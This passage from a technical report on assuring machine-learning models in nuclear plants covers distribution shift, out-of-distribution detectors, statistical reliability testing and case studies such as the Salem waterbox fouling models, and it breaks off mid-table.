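A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data a system receives in use. In a covariate shift, the frequencies of the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same. A run of cold winters would cause a covariate shift. The earlier pump model missed seven times as many blockages when the share of blockages that occurred in cold water rose from 1 to 10 per cent.

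In a concept shift, the inputs occur as often as before, but the right answers change. Suppose the plant installs a heat exchanger that needs more cooling water. Flow at 75 per cent of normal used to be acceptable but should now raise the alarm, even though the pump produces that reading as often as before. In Pai's sum for the probability of failure, a covariate shift changes P(x), while a concept shift changes 1(x), which indicates whether the output is wrong.

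A detector that examines only the inputs cannot catch a pure concept shift, because the inputs look the same as before. To catch one, the plant has to keep checking the model's output, whether or not it raised an alarm, against what inspectors find in the pump line.

### How models perform on unfamiliar data

Walker and colleagues used three and a half years of data from a condensate pump to test several models that predict the temperature of the pump motor's stator (its stationary part) from other readings. They trained the models only on records in which the water temperature changed by 15 °F or less across the pump system, then tested them on 972 records with a larger change. Each model also gave a range that should have contained the true temperature 95 per cent of the time. The table shows how often it did. Distance compares a test record with the nearest training record and is the largest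 difference in any one signal, in standard deviations.

| Distance from training data | Random forest | Linear model | Polynomial model | Radial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 42.9% | 35.2% | 52.5% | 17.8% |
| 5–10 | 10.5% | 4.7% | 98.9% | 14.2% |
| 10–15 | 25.0% | 12.0% | 100% | 7.6% |
| Over 15 | 4.0% | 12.0% | 100% | 0% |

The polynomial model seems to do well at long distances only because its ranges were too wide to be useful. The radial model, which combines bell-shaped curves, gave much the same temperature for all the most distant records, with a narrow range around it, so an operator who relied on its stated confidence would have had no warning.

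### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Two models trained the same way on the same data can also respond differently to new conditions. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used during training. On ordinary test images, their average accuracy was 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, average accuracy fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the altered ones.

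The models also disagreed more often when photographs showed the same kinds of object in unusual settings. Any two models gave different answers for about 25 per cent of ordinary photographs, but for 51 per cent of these. Models pretrained on a much larger collection were more accurate on all these tests but still varied in the same way.

D'Amour and colleagues call the cause underspecification, which means that many different models are equally acceptable given the training data and test score. The wrong cues described earlier, such as the source tag on horse pictures, are a different problem because they can make every well-trained model fail in the same way. With underspecification, some of the models may be sound, but the test score does not show which. A coverage figure would not show this either, because all 50 classifiers had the same training data.

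The same problem appeared in a medical model designed for real use, which detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. The researchers trained ten versions, again changing only the random numbers. Accuracy varied significantly more between versions on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data.

They recommend stress-testing the behaviour the application requires. For the pump, engineers could add a 5 per cent offset to the vibration signal or test separately on cold-water records, and compare how several trained versions perform.

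### How detectors recognise unfamiliar inputs

One group of detectors measures distance. The program records the activations in the network's last layer before the output, a list of numbers that researchers call its feature space. It calculates the average activations μ for each class, such as "normal" and "blocking", and a table Σ of how the activations vary together. For a new input with activations e(x), it then calculates:

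D² = min over classes of (e(x) − μ) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ)ᵀ

D is the Mahalanobis distance. Unlike the nearest-record distance used to measure coverage, it accounts for quantities that normally rise and fall together. The detector flags the input if D is above a threshold, which developers often set so that 95 per cent of familiar inputs pass. The same calculation works on the original sensor signals.

A density model instead learns how likely each input is. A common type, the flow-based model, converts an input x by reversible steps into numbers z that follow a simple bell curve. It then calculates:

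log p(x) = log p(z) + log |∂z/∂x|

The last term corrects for how much the conversion stretches or squeezes the space around x. A low p(x) suggests that the input is unfamiliar.

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately for the same task, usually from different random starting weights. If one pump model gives a 99 per cent chance of a blockage and another gives 1 per cent, their average is 50 per cent. The average is also 50 per cent if both models give 50 per cent, but then both outputs indicate an ambiguous reading. Ensemble detectors distinguish the two cases by subtracting the average uncertainty of the individual models from the uncertainty of their combined answer. The difference measures how much the models disagree, and disagreement may mean that the training data did not determine the answer.

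Conformal prediction can turn any of these scores into a threshold with a guarantee. The developers calculate the scores of n normal records that they did not use for training, and sort them from most to least familiar. If they want to flag at most a share α of normal readings, they put the threshold at position:

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 records and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th score. A new normal reading then has at least a 95 per cent chance of passing, whatever the distribution of the data and however poor the model. The proof assumes that the old records and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new score is therefore equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking.

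The detector's guarantee limits false alarms only if later readings do not differ systematically from earlier ones, and drift breaks this assumption. The guarantee also sets no minimum for the share of unfamiliar readings that the detector catches.

The same method can give a set of possible labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. To guarantee this for blockages, the developers must use scores from blockages. If the plant has recorded only three, k is 4 for a 95 per cent guarantee, and because there is no fourth score, every set would have to include "blocking". Before any set could leave it out, the developers would need at least 19 separate blockages for a 95 per cent guarantee and at least 999 for 99.9 per cent.

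### Two normal readings in a new combination

Suppose the pump is centrifugal, so its motor current normally falls with its flow. In the training records, flow averages 85 per cent of normal with a standard deviation of 15 points, and current averages 95 per cent with a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation between the two is 0.9. Plastic sheeting then wraps around the impeller. It cuts flow to 70 per cent but also drags on the motor, so the current stays at 100 per cent.

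Each reading is only one standard deviation from its average, but the combination is new. A familiar reading with the same flow would have a current of about 90 per cent. For two signals that are a and b standard deviations from their averages, with correlation r, the Mahalanobis distance is given by:

D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

D is 4.5 for the new reading and 1.0 for the familiar one. The table compares the detectors.

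| Detector | Would it notice the sheeting? |
|---|---|
| Limits on each signal | No, because both readings are within limits |
| Distance from the averages, ignoring correlation | No, because both combinations are at a distance of 1.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance on the signals | Yes |
| Mahalanobis distance on the activations | Perhaps, but not if the network ignores motor current |
| Density model of the signals | Yes, if it has learned the correlation; a two-signal bell curve makes the new reading 13,000 times less likely |
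| Ensemble | Only if the models respond differently to the unusual current |
| Conformal prediction | Depends on which of these scores it uses |

### The cost of each error

A detector can miss an unfamiliar reading or flag a familiar one. If it misses the sheeting, the alarm may not sound while the impeller is being damaged. If it flags a normal reading, operators inspect a healthy pump or switch to a spare. If most flags are false, operators may stop acting on them.

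Walker and colleagues give invented costs for a similar choice about pump fouling. Recovering from a fouled pump costs 1,000, maintenance after a warning costs 100, and doing no maintenance costs 10. If maintenance always prevents the failure, it is worthwhile at these costs whenever the chance of fouling is above about 9 per cent. A plant would have to use its own costs, including any effect on safety.

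A threshold that passes 95 per cent of normal readings would be impractical for continuous monitoring, because at one reading a minute it would produce an average of 72 false flags a day. Reducing that to one a month would require a threshold loose enough to flag only about one normal reading in 43,000, and the detector would then miss more unfamiliar readings.

Hodge and colleagues therefore want requirements to state both rates, for example by setting the highest acceptable share of false flags at a given detection rate. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 image models with detectors that use the model's confidence in its answer. When the detectors passed 95 per cent of familiar images, they missed over 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones on average.

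### Unfamiliar inputs that pass as familiar

Density models can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar data than to data like their training set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow-based model on small photographs of animals and vehicles. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a more likely image. New photographs of the same kinds averaged 3.46, while pictures of house numbers averaged 2.39. Two other types of density model had the same problem.

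*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that this happens particularly when the foreign data are simpler than the training data. A frozen sensor is an example. Suppose a normal vibration signal varies randomly around its average, and the model reads 60 independent values. The single most likely sequence has every value exactly at the average, although a working sensor would practically never produce it. If the sensor froze at its average, a bell-curve model would rate the frozen signal about ten trillion times more likely than a typical normal one.

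In reply, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed checking whether the likelihood is typical of the training data, which treats unusually high values as suspicious as well as unusually low ones. This would catch the frozen sensor, and it worked in several of the difficult image cases. Li and colleagues object that "typical" has several definitions, which can give very different results, and that the choice between them can be arbitrary.

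Detectors that use a classifier's activations have a different weakness, because the classifier may not learn features it doesn't need for its task. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with a score of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, so it had not learned the difference. Likewise, a pump network that needs only flow and vibration to recognise weed might never learn how current and flow are related.

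The usual ways of detecting unfamiliar inputs also have limits. Ensembles can get worse at it as their training data grow, because the models increasingly agree, even on inputs that none of them has seen. Developers can add a class for "anything else", but it works only for inputs similar to the examples they choose. In one test, a network that learned this class from cups and skyscrapers recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice. Larger models trained on more data did better, but even the largest could not distinguish some unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

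### When detection cannot be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied when any algorithm could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar data alone, in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 paper. They call detection learnable if some algorithm's error approaches the lowest possible value as training records accumulate, in every one of a given set of possible situations.

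They prove that this is impossible if the set includes every situation, because familiar and unfamiliar data may overlap. An early jellyfish blockage might give the same readings as a partly closed valve. Detection can be impossible even without overlap, because the same records can fit many different boundaries between familiar and unfamiliar data. When there is no overlap, detectors built from standard, fully connected neural networks can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Four pump signals with a hundred possible values each meet that condition, but a few years of records may still not be enough.

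Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the earlier theory too pessimistic. They agree that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar data is not enough to make detection learnable, but prove that a minimum gap between them is. If the familiar data are also confined to a region of limited size, developers can calculate in advance how many records they need. They suggest that detectors may do reasonably well on standard tests because the test data have such helpful properties. The sheeting produces readings separated from the familiar ones by a gap, but the early jellyfish blockage does not.

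Nobody can assemble a test set of unforeseen conditions. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) observes that a detector that works well on one kind of unseen data will always fail on some other kind, unless developers know something about the data in advance. The pump's developers could leave out every record of blockages caused by ice, build the detector from the rest, and check whether it flags the ice. They could then do the same for each other known cause. But catching nine of ten known causes would not mean the detector had a 90 per cent chance of catching a new one.

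### Adapting to change

Li and colleagues argue that developers must decide whether a model should detect a change or keep working despite it. The pump alarm should keep working when the water is slightly warmer, and a detector that flagged every warm day would be a nuisance. The two aims can conflict. When the researchers trained a network to give low-confidence predictions on foreign images, it detected most of them better, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10 per cent.

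Some recent methods adapt the model while it is in use. In *Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems Under Unknown Operating Conditions*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first train a model to cope with varied operating conditions. Once the model is in service, their program selects new readings that it classes as reliable and uses them to update the model, without an engineer having to label them. On gearbox and motor data, this approach diagnosed faults more accurately than competing methods.

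In a nuclear plant, the model's weights would then no longer be the approved ones. The program might also select readings from a slowly drifting sensor and train the model to treat them as normal. Engineers could avoid both problems by collecting the new readings, checking the sensor and the labels, and retraining the model offline. They would have to repeat the stress tests before installing the new version, because it could match the old one's test score and still behave differently in the next cold winter.

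## How much reliability can tests and coverage support?

Stress tests and detectors can reveal weaknesses in a model, but checking it against a reliability target requires an estimate of its failure probability. The most direct way to get this estimate is to run the finished model on many realistic demands and count the failures. For the pump alarm, each demand is a real blockage, and a failure is a blockage that doesn't raise the alarm.

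### The number of failure-free tests

If the probability of failure on demand is p, the model has a chance of 1 − p of passing one test and (1 − p)ⁿ of passing n independent tests. The developers need enough tests that a model with a failure probability of p or worse would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing them all:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

This gives 2,995 tests for a probability of 0.001 and 29,956 for 0.0001. The table's last column assumes a plant with 50 blockages a year.

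| Probability of failure to rule out | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence | Years of blockages for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 44 | 0.6 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 60 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 600 |

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the rounded rule that supporting a failure probability of at most p takes 3/p tests without a failure for 95 per cent confidence, and 4.6/p for 99 per cent. With one failure, the developers would need about 4,740 tests to support a probability of 0.001 at 95 per cent confidence. If they retrained the model to correct the failure, they would have a new model and would have to start counting again.

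### What the calculation assumes

The tests must be independent, so the 5,400 readings from three half-hour blockages in the earlier example count as three tests. The aircraft sign detector that Pai analyses has the same problem, because the 12 successive images it examines of each sign are closely related. Pai assumes independence when setting the detector's requirements, but warns against assuming it when checking whether the detector meets them.

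The inputs must also occur as often in the tests as in operation. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two distributions be identical, because one missing input can matter. They describe software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. If the operating records never contain that combination but the new plant sometimes produces it, the software will fail there despite its excellent record. A change in frequency alone can invalidate the result, as when cold-water blockages became more common in the earlier pump example.

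The model and everything else that affects it must stay the same throughout. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

Finally, the claim depends on judging every test result correctly. If the pump's inspectors overlook half of the blockages that the system misses, 2,995 apparently failure-free tests support only a claim that the failure probability is below 0.002.

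The result of a reliability test can depend heavily on what the testers count as a failure. In *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach*, Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017) tested a conventional digital system that protects an experimental loop in a US test reactor. They drew 10,000 accident scenarios from the reactor's risk model, simulated the pressure, temperature and flow in each, and fed the resulting signals to the system. At first, 45 shutdown signals seemed late and 16 early. The researchers traced these to small inaccuracies in the equipment that passes signals in and out, and counted no failures.

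In an earlier run of the same scenarios, the system once appeared not to shut down. The researchers could not reproduce this and attributed it to the test equipment. No failures in 10,000 tests gives a 95 per cent upper limit of about 0.00030 on the probability of failure per test, whereas one failure would give 0.00047. The researchers also had a clear rule for the right answer, because the system had to act when two of three sensors crossed a limit, but the pump's developers have no such rule for a blockage.

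The University of Bristol's *New statistical testing methods enhance confidence in software for safe nuclear energy* says the university's research was a major factor in ONR's decision to recommend statistical testing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing when validating SIL 4 software, but recognises that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

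### Why testing cannot reach the lowest failure rates

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to see a failure in a flight system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure, and testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years.

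Finding and fixing faults during testing does not help enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which a program became more reliable as researchers removed its bugs. On that trend, the program would reach the target reliability after researchers removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

They make an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but that engineers can test quickly. At a tenth of a second per test, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day, and to 16 days for one that receives one a month. The pump alarm faces about one blockage a week, so simulated blockages could speed up its testing considerably if they were realistic.

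Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. An observer who starts with no knowledge of the system and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000. To give it the same chance of running for a billion hours, the observer would first have to see it run for a billion hours without failure.

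Other evidence helps less than one might hope. If a developer's last ten systems all met their targets, and the assessor knows nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next system a (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92 per cent, chance of meeting its target. They calculate that a good record and a long failure-free test together are more convincing than either alone, but not dramatically so.

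Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that the limit on the reliability tests can support depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford. Readers had often taken the 1993 paper to set a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. Faster computers had already made much longer simulated tests possible. With such tests, the main doubt is whether the test equipment works and whether the program that marks the results is right, and running more tests on the same equipment won't remove it. Targets had also become stricter, from 10⁻⁷ for the protection system at the Sizewell B reactor to 10⁻⁹ for that of the proposed UK EPR.

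### Testing cell by cell

Coverage can show where the tests were concentrated. Engineers divide the operating conditions into cells, as they do when measuring coverage, and estimate how often demands fall in each. These frequencies form the operational profile. The overall failure probability is then a weighted sum:

P(failure) = Σ (share of demands in cell i) × (failure probability in cell i)

This lets the pump's engineers recalculate the result after a change in the weather without repeating the tests, but it doesn't reduce the number of tests needed. If they divide 3,000 failure-free tests equally among 100 cells, each cell has only 30, and the upper limit for each is 0.095. Supporting a limit of 0.001 in every cell would take 299,500 tests.

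Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, tried to get round this by generating extra test inputs. They divided the input space into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same right answer, which they took from a labelled record in the cell. A program then ran the network on many random inputs from each cell and counted the wrong answers. They estimated how often inputs fall in each cell from the density of the data around it.

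The method was tested on three artificial sets of points in a square and two public image collections. For the images, a compressed description defined the cells, and only the most frequent cells were examined.

| Data | Error on test data | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Points, main example | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Points, sparse | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Points, dense | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| Handwritten digits | 2.35% | 3.65% |
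| Everyday objects | 8.53% | 23.44% |

The image estimates are higher than the test error because small changes to the images often changed the networks' answers. The low estimates for the points are more worrying. The method assumes that the test data represent operating conditions. If they do, the test error estimates the same probability as the method, so an estimate of 0.83 per cent is hard to reconcile with a test error of 8 per cent.

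Empty cells are a likely cause of the gap, which is smallest for the dense data, where fewer cells should be empty. When a cell contains no labelled record, the method treats the network's most common answer there as correct, so a cell in which the network is always wrong counts as having no failures. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption and suggest that people may have to label inputs from regions where the network performs badly.

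Their upper limits also need checking. For the main example, they report a 97.5 per cent upper limit of 0.4899 per cent, barely above the estimate. Their formula gives this limit only if the values they list as variances are standard deviations. If the values are variances, the limit is about 0.9 per cent.

### Estimating the share of unseen conditions

Records of past operation can also help to estimate how often conditions will arise that the records do not contain. The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, uses the cells that appear exactly once:

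unseen share ≈ number of cells seen once / number of records

Suppose the owners of many identical pumps pool 10,000 operational records, each from a separate blockage, and 40 cells contain exactly one record. The estimate is that about 0.4 per cent (40/10,000) of future blockages should fall in cells with no record. The reasoning is that removing a record at random would empty its cell only if the cell held no other records, which is true for 40 of the 10,000 records.

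The records must be independent. If the developers used a reading from every second instead, neighbouring readings would usually share a cell, few cells would appear only once, and the estimate would be much too low. The estimate also depends on the width of the bands, and it cannot account for a condition that the chosen parameters do not describe, such as the swarm of jellyfish.

Now suppose the developers train the model on these records and then run 2,995 failure-free tests on a rig that can reproduce only the recorded conditions. The limit of 0.001 applies to 99.6 per cent of blockages. For the rest, they rely on a detector of unfamiliar inputs that misses 10 per cent of them. If the model fails on every one that the detector misses, and operators respond safely to every one it flags, the sum is:

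0.996 × 0.001 + 0.004 × 0.10 ≈ 0.0014

The total of 0.0014 is neither a best estimate nor a 95 per cent upper limit, because it combines a 95 per cent upper limit (0.001), two point estimates (0.004 and the detector's 10 per cent) and a worst-case assumption that the model always fails when the detector does. The 10 per cent probably comes from tests on kinds of unfamiliar input that the developers already knew about. To get a 95 per cent upper limit on the total, the developers could use an upper limit of about 98.3 per cent confidence for each of the three uncertain quantities, which would keep the combined chance of error within 5 per cent.

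The result depends heavily on how many unfamiliar blockages the detector misses. If it missed 60 per cent, the average miss rate of the image detectors that Li and colleagues tested, the total would be 0.0034. The developers could avoid the second term by drawing their tests from real operation, because unseen conditions would then appear in the tests as often as they do at the plant.

### Generalisation bounds

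A model's generalisation error is its average error on new inputs that occur as they do in operation. For a model that gives yes-or-no answers, Pai proves that this equals the probability of failure. A generalisation bound limits how far it can be from the error measured on a data set. One common bound, from Hoeffding's inequality, states that with n independent samples, the chance of a gap larger than ε is at most δ if:

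n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai's sign detector may miss up to 12.4 per cent of individual images, and its developers aim for 10 per cent in testing. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the difference between these rates, and δ to 0.001, which requires 26,393 independent images. For the pump, an ε of 0.001 and a δ of 0.05 would require 1.84 million blockages, about 600 times as many as the failure-free calculation.

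The bound is loose because it must hold for any distribution of results, including one in which the model is wrong half the time. The required number of samples also grows with the square of the precision, so a gap one tenth as large requires 100 times as many samples. Pai suggests that a normal approximation could give a smaller number if its assumptions hold. But this approximation is a poor choice for very reliable models because it gives a margin of error of zero when a test contains no failures.

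The formula above works only for data that played no part in choosing the model. A bound based on the training data must also allow for every model that training could have produced. A pump network with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each has 2³²⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. To allow for all of them, the developers would need about 1.1 million independent training records just to show that the true error is within 10 percentage points of the training error.

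### Can an explanation reduce the testing?

An explanation that comes with a formal proof can replace some tests. If a proof covers the 80 per cent of blockages with the lowest flow, the model can fail on up to 0.005 of the remainder and still meet the overall failure limit of 0.001. The engineers then need only 598 failure-free tests on the remaining blockages. This saves time if they can produce those blockages on a rig, but waiting for 598 of them to occur at the plant would still take 60 years.

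Without a proof, an explanation can reduce the testing needed only by giving the assessor more confidence before testing begins. Bayesian inference combines this prior confidence with the test results. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) and *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describe a conservative version in which the assessor states only part of a prior, such as being 80 per cent sure that the failure probability is at most 0.0001. Many complete priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable result after testing.

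In this case, the least favourable prior puts the 80 per cent at exactly 0.0001 and the other 20 per cent just above the target of 0.001, where faults would be hardest to expose. With a prior confidence of θ, the confidence that the model meets the target after n failure-free tests is at least:

θ(0.9999)ⁿ / ( θ(0.9999)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(0.999)ⁿ )

| Prior confidence in 0.0001 or better | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence in 0.001 |
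|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

A weak prior can therefore require more tests than the standard 2,995. The two 95 per cent figures mean different things, because the standard calculation does not give the probability that this particular model is good. An assessor who is 80 per cent sure that the model meets the target failure probability of 0.001, but has no other prior belief about it, may still be 80 per cent sure after any number of successful tests. This is because the failure probability could be just above or just below 0.001, and tests cannot distinguish the two.

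*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when tests may be correlated and the prior evidence is weak, more successes can eventually lower an assessor's conservative confidence. A very long run of successes may mean only that the engineers have, in effect, repeated one test.

The hardest part is justifying the prior. Zhao and colleagues propose basing it on evidence of robustness, which they measure by testing around known inputs. Interpretability can also provide a limit on the error rate. Gross and colleagues used their understanding of small transformers to prove an error rate of at most 4.7 per cent (0.047). But a limit that high would not shorten the pump's testing, because the least favourable prior puts all its probability at 0.0001 and just above 0.001, both well below the limit.

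A clean result from a method checked against planted faults can also reduce the number of tests needed. In the earlier example, 20 per cent of pump models depended on a wrong cue, and a clean result from a method that finds 60 per cent of such faults reduced the probability of this dependence to about 9 per cent. If every model without a wrong cue had a failure probability of 0.0001 or lower, the clean result would raise the prior confidence in meeting that limit from 80 to 91 per cent and cut the tests needed from 1,731 to 713. With a method that finds only 10 per cent of the faults, the developers would still need 1,614 tests.

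That calculation infers a failure probability of 0.0001 from the absence of a wrong cue. The inference is doubtful because a model free of wrong cues can still miss blockages that look like a partly closed valve. The developers could try to support it with experience of similar models. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, they would need 18 out of 18 such models to have met the 0.0001 figure to be 95 per cent confident that the next one will. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that just one of those 18 met it would take 29,956 failure-free tests, ten times as many as the prior was supposed to save.

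## What happened when this evidence was used in nuclear work?

Nuclear researchers have tried explanations and coverage checks on plant data, in a reactor control design, and in a mock safety submission. None of the published cases below ended with a regulator approving a safety function. In most of them, the people who produced the evidence also judged it.

The basic idea is older than today's interest in AI. In on-line monitoring, a program uses related instruments to estimate what each instrument should read, and flags any that have drifted. Dennis cites the NRC's 2000 evaluation of this practice and a later review, NUREG/CR-6895, as precedents for reviewing modern machine learning.

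### Fouled waterboxes at Salem

The closest real counterpart to the pump example is at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. Its cooling-water pumps draw from a river, and grass and debris build up in the waterboxes, the chambers that feed water into the condenser tubes. *Technical Basis for Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Adoption* (Agarwal, Walker and colleagues, 2022) describes models trained to recognise this fouling, so that the plant could base maintenance on the equipment's condition. The models would not protect the reactor, but fouling is expensive. In July 2018, the temperature rise across one waterbox increased from 14 to 16 °F and the pump's motor current from 231 to 245 amps. After a crew cleaned the waterbox in August, the plant regained 30 to 40 megawatts of output.

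The models used five signals: the temperature rise, the motor current, and the temperatures of the motor's stator, inboard bearing and outboard bearing. The first model, built from many decision trees, was trained on all the pumps but one and correctly classified 89.3 per cent of the records from the pump left out. SHAP attributed its predictions mostly to the temperature rise, which engineers expect to increase as debris blocks the flow.

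The researchers then trained random forests and neural networks on different sets of signals. They divided the records into four periods and tested each model on a period left out of its training. The table shows the average test accuracy.

| Signals used | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 83.8% | 82.6% |
| Temperature rise and motor current | 80.1% | 80.5% |
| Those two and outboard-bearing temperature | 85.5% | 83.0% |
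| All except temperature rise | 83.4% | 80.2% |

The standard deviations are about 3 to 4 percentage points, so many of these differences could be due to chance. The random forest lost only 0.4 points when retrained without the temperature rise, although SHAP had rated that signal nearly three times as important as any other. These results are compatible because a retrained model can use the other signals.

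For the first model, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that training without the temperature rise could significantly reduce performance, while training without the outboard-bearing temperature has only a marginal effect. The scores on the training data support this. On the test pump, however, F1 was lower without the bearing temperature (0.82) than without the temperature rise (0.88), so someone who read only the conclusion might worry about the wrong sensor.

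The bearing temperature is also the most interesting signal for an assessor, because it mostly follows the weather. In one LIME explanation, a low bearing temperature counted towards a diagnosis of fouling. The researchers suspected the model had learned that fouling is more common in winter, not that fouling affects the bearing. If so, this is the same kind of wrong cue as in the pump example, but in real data and with the seasons reversed.

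They suggested adding the outside air temperature as an input to find out. A more direct test would be to replace the bearing temperatures in the winter fouling records with summer ones and count how many cases the model then misses. Until someone does this, there is good reason to suspect that the model relies on the season, but no confirmation. The best-scoring models in the table all used the bearing temperature, which may be reasonable for planning maintenance if fouling is more likely in winter. But the waterbox fouling that cut the plant's output by 30 to 40 megawatts happened in July, and a model that associates warmer bearings with the absence of fouling could be slow to detect such a case.

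The explanations were less helpful about motor current. The plant's engineers regard it as a major sign of fouling, but it sometimes rises and sometimes falls, and the first model gave it little weight. For the later models, LIME ranked motor current second, while SHAP ranked the bearing temperature second. The researchers attribute the disagreement to how the two methods calculate importance. That is probably right, but an engineer still wouldn't know which signal to watch.

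They also tried removing signals from a trained model, as if a sensor had failed. For one record of a fouled waterbox in February 2018, the first model gave a 94 per cent probability of fouling with all five signals, 82 per cent without the motor current and 68 per cent without the temperature rise. A single record cannot show how well the model generally works when sensors fail. A missing reading is also easier to handle than a frozen one, because the program can detect that it is missing.

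The study was useful for maintenance planning. To support a safety claim, the researchers would have needed to take a limit on missed fouling from an analysis of the plant. Accuracy combines missed fouling with false alarms, so an 85.5 per cent score could hide a high rate of either.

### Whether users trust the model

The Idaho team built an application that shows the diagnosis, the model's confidence, a SHAP or LIME chart, and a warning if the readings are unlike the training data. Walker and colleagues report that, in an early trial, staff who monitor plant equipment treated the model as one source of information among several. They were more willing to trust it when they could check its answer against other readings.

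The team then showed a simplified version to people at a nuclear instrumentation conference in 2023 and received 32 survey responses.

| Question | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the application give enough information to trust its recommendation? | 27 | 5 | 0 |
| Did the feature-importance chart make you more comfortable with it? | 28 | 4 | 0 |
| Would you make decisions without fully understanding the algorithm? | 11 | 12 | 9 |
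| Would you trust the model if it contradicted your own conclusion? | 7 | 16 | 9 |

Nearly everyone liked the chart, but only seven would have followed the model against their own judgement. One respondent said they would investigate the first such disagreement and, if the model proved correct, be more willing to accept its answer later. That seems sensible, although one correct answer is very weak evidence that the next will be correct.

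Walker and colleagues caution that the respondents probably did not include the plant staff they had designed the application for. A larger limitation is that the survey covered trust but did not test whether people could tell a right diagnosis from a wrong one. In the dog-breed experiment described earlier, many people who saw explanations of a flawed classifier could not decide whether to recommend it. A chart that makes 28 of 32 people more comfortable would be harmful if it had the same effect when the model was faulty.

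The team proposed a follow-up study in which plant staff would decide whether to perform or delay maintenance in 12 scenarios, some with a recommendation from the model and some without. The team would mainly measure participants' confidence, but would also record their speed and accuracy. The team would treat higher confidence as better decision-making, but participants could also become more confident in wrong decisions. Accuracy would be a better main measure, especially in scenarios where the model is wrong. The study would also not show whether the explanations helped, because it only compares decisions made with and without a recommendation.

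### Combining evidence into one number

In *Trustworthiness modeling and evaluation for a nearly autonomous management and control system*, Wang, Dinh and Lin (2024) tried to calculate how strongly people should believe that an AI system is right. The system, NAMAC, is a research design that recommends control actions to the operators of an advanced reactor. It uses digital twins, which are models that imitate the reactor. One twin estimates conditions that no sensor measures, such as peak fuel temperature, and another predicts the effects of an action. If the reactor later departs too far from the prediction, NAMAC sends the operators a command to shut it down.

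The researchers put the evidence into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked claims in which belief in the lower claims determines belief in the top claim. They rated eight properties of the development work as high, medium or low, and converted these ratings to beliefs of 100, 70 and 20 per cent. They chose the conversion and the weights using their own judgement.

| Claim about the digital twins | Ratings | Belief | Weight |
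|---|---|---|---|
| The training data are adequate | Medium, medium, low, low | 45% | 40% |
| The training was adequate | Medium, high | 85% | 30% |
| The assessment was adequate | Low, low | 20% | 20% |
| The requirements are right | Assumed | 100% | 10% |

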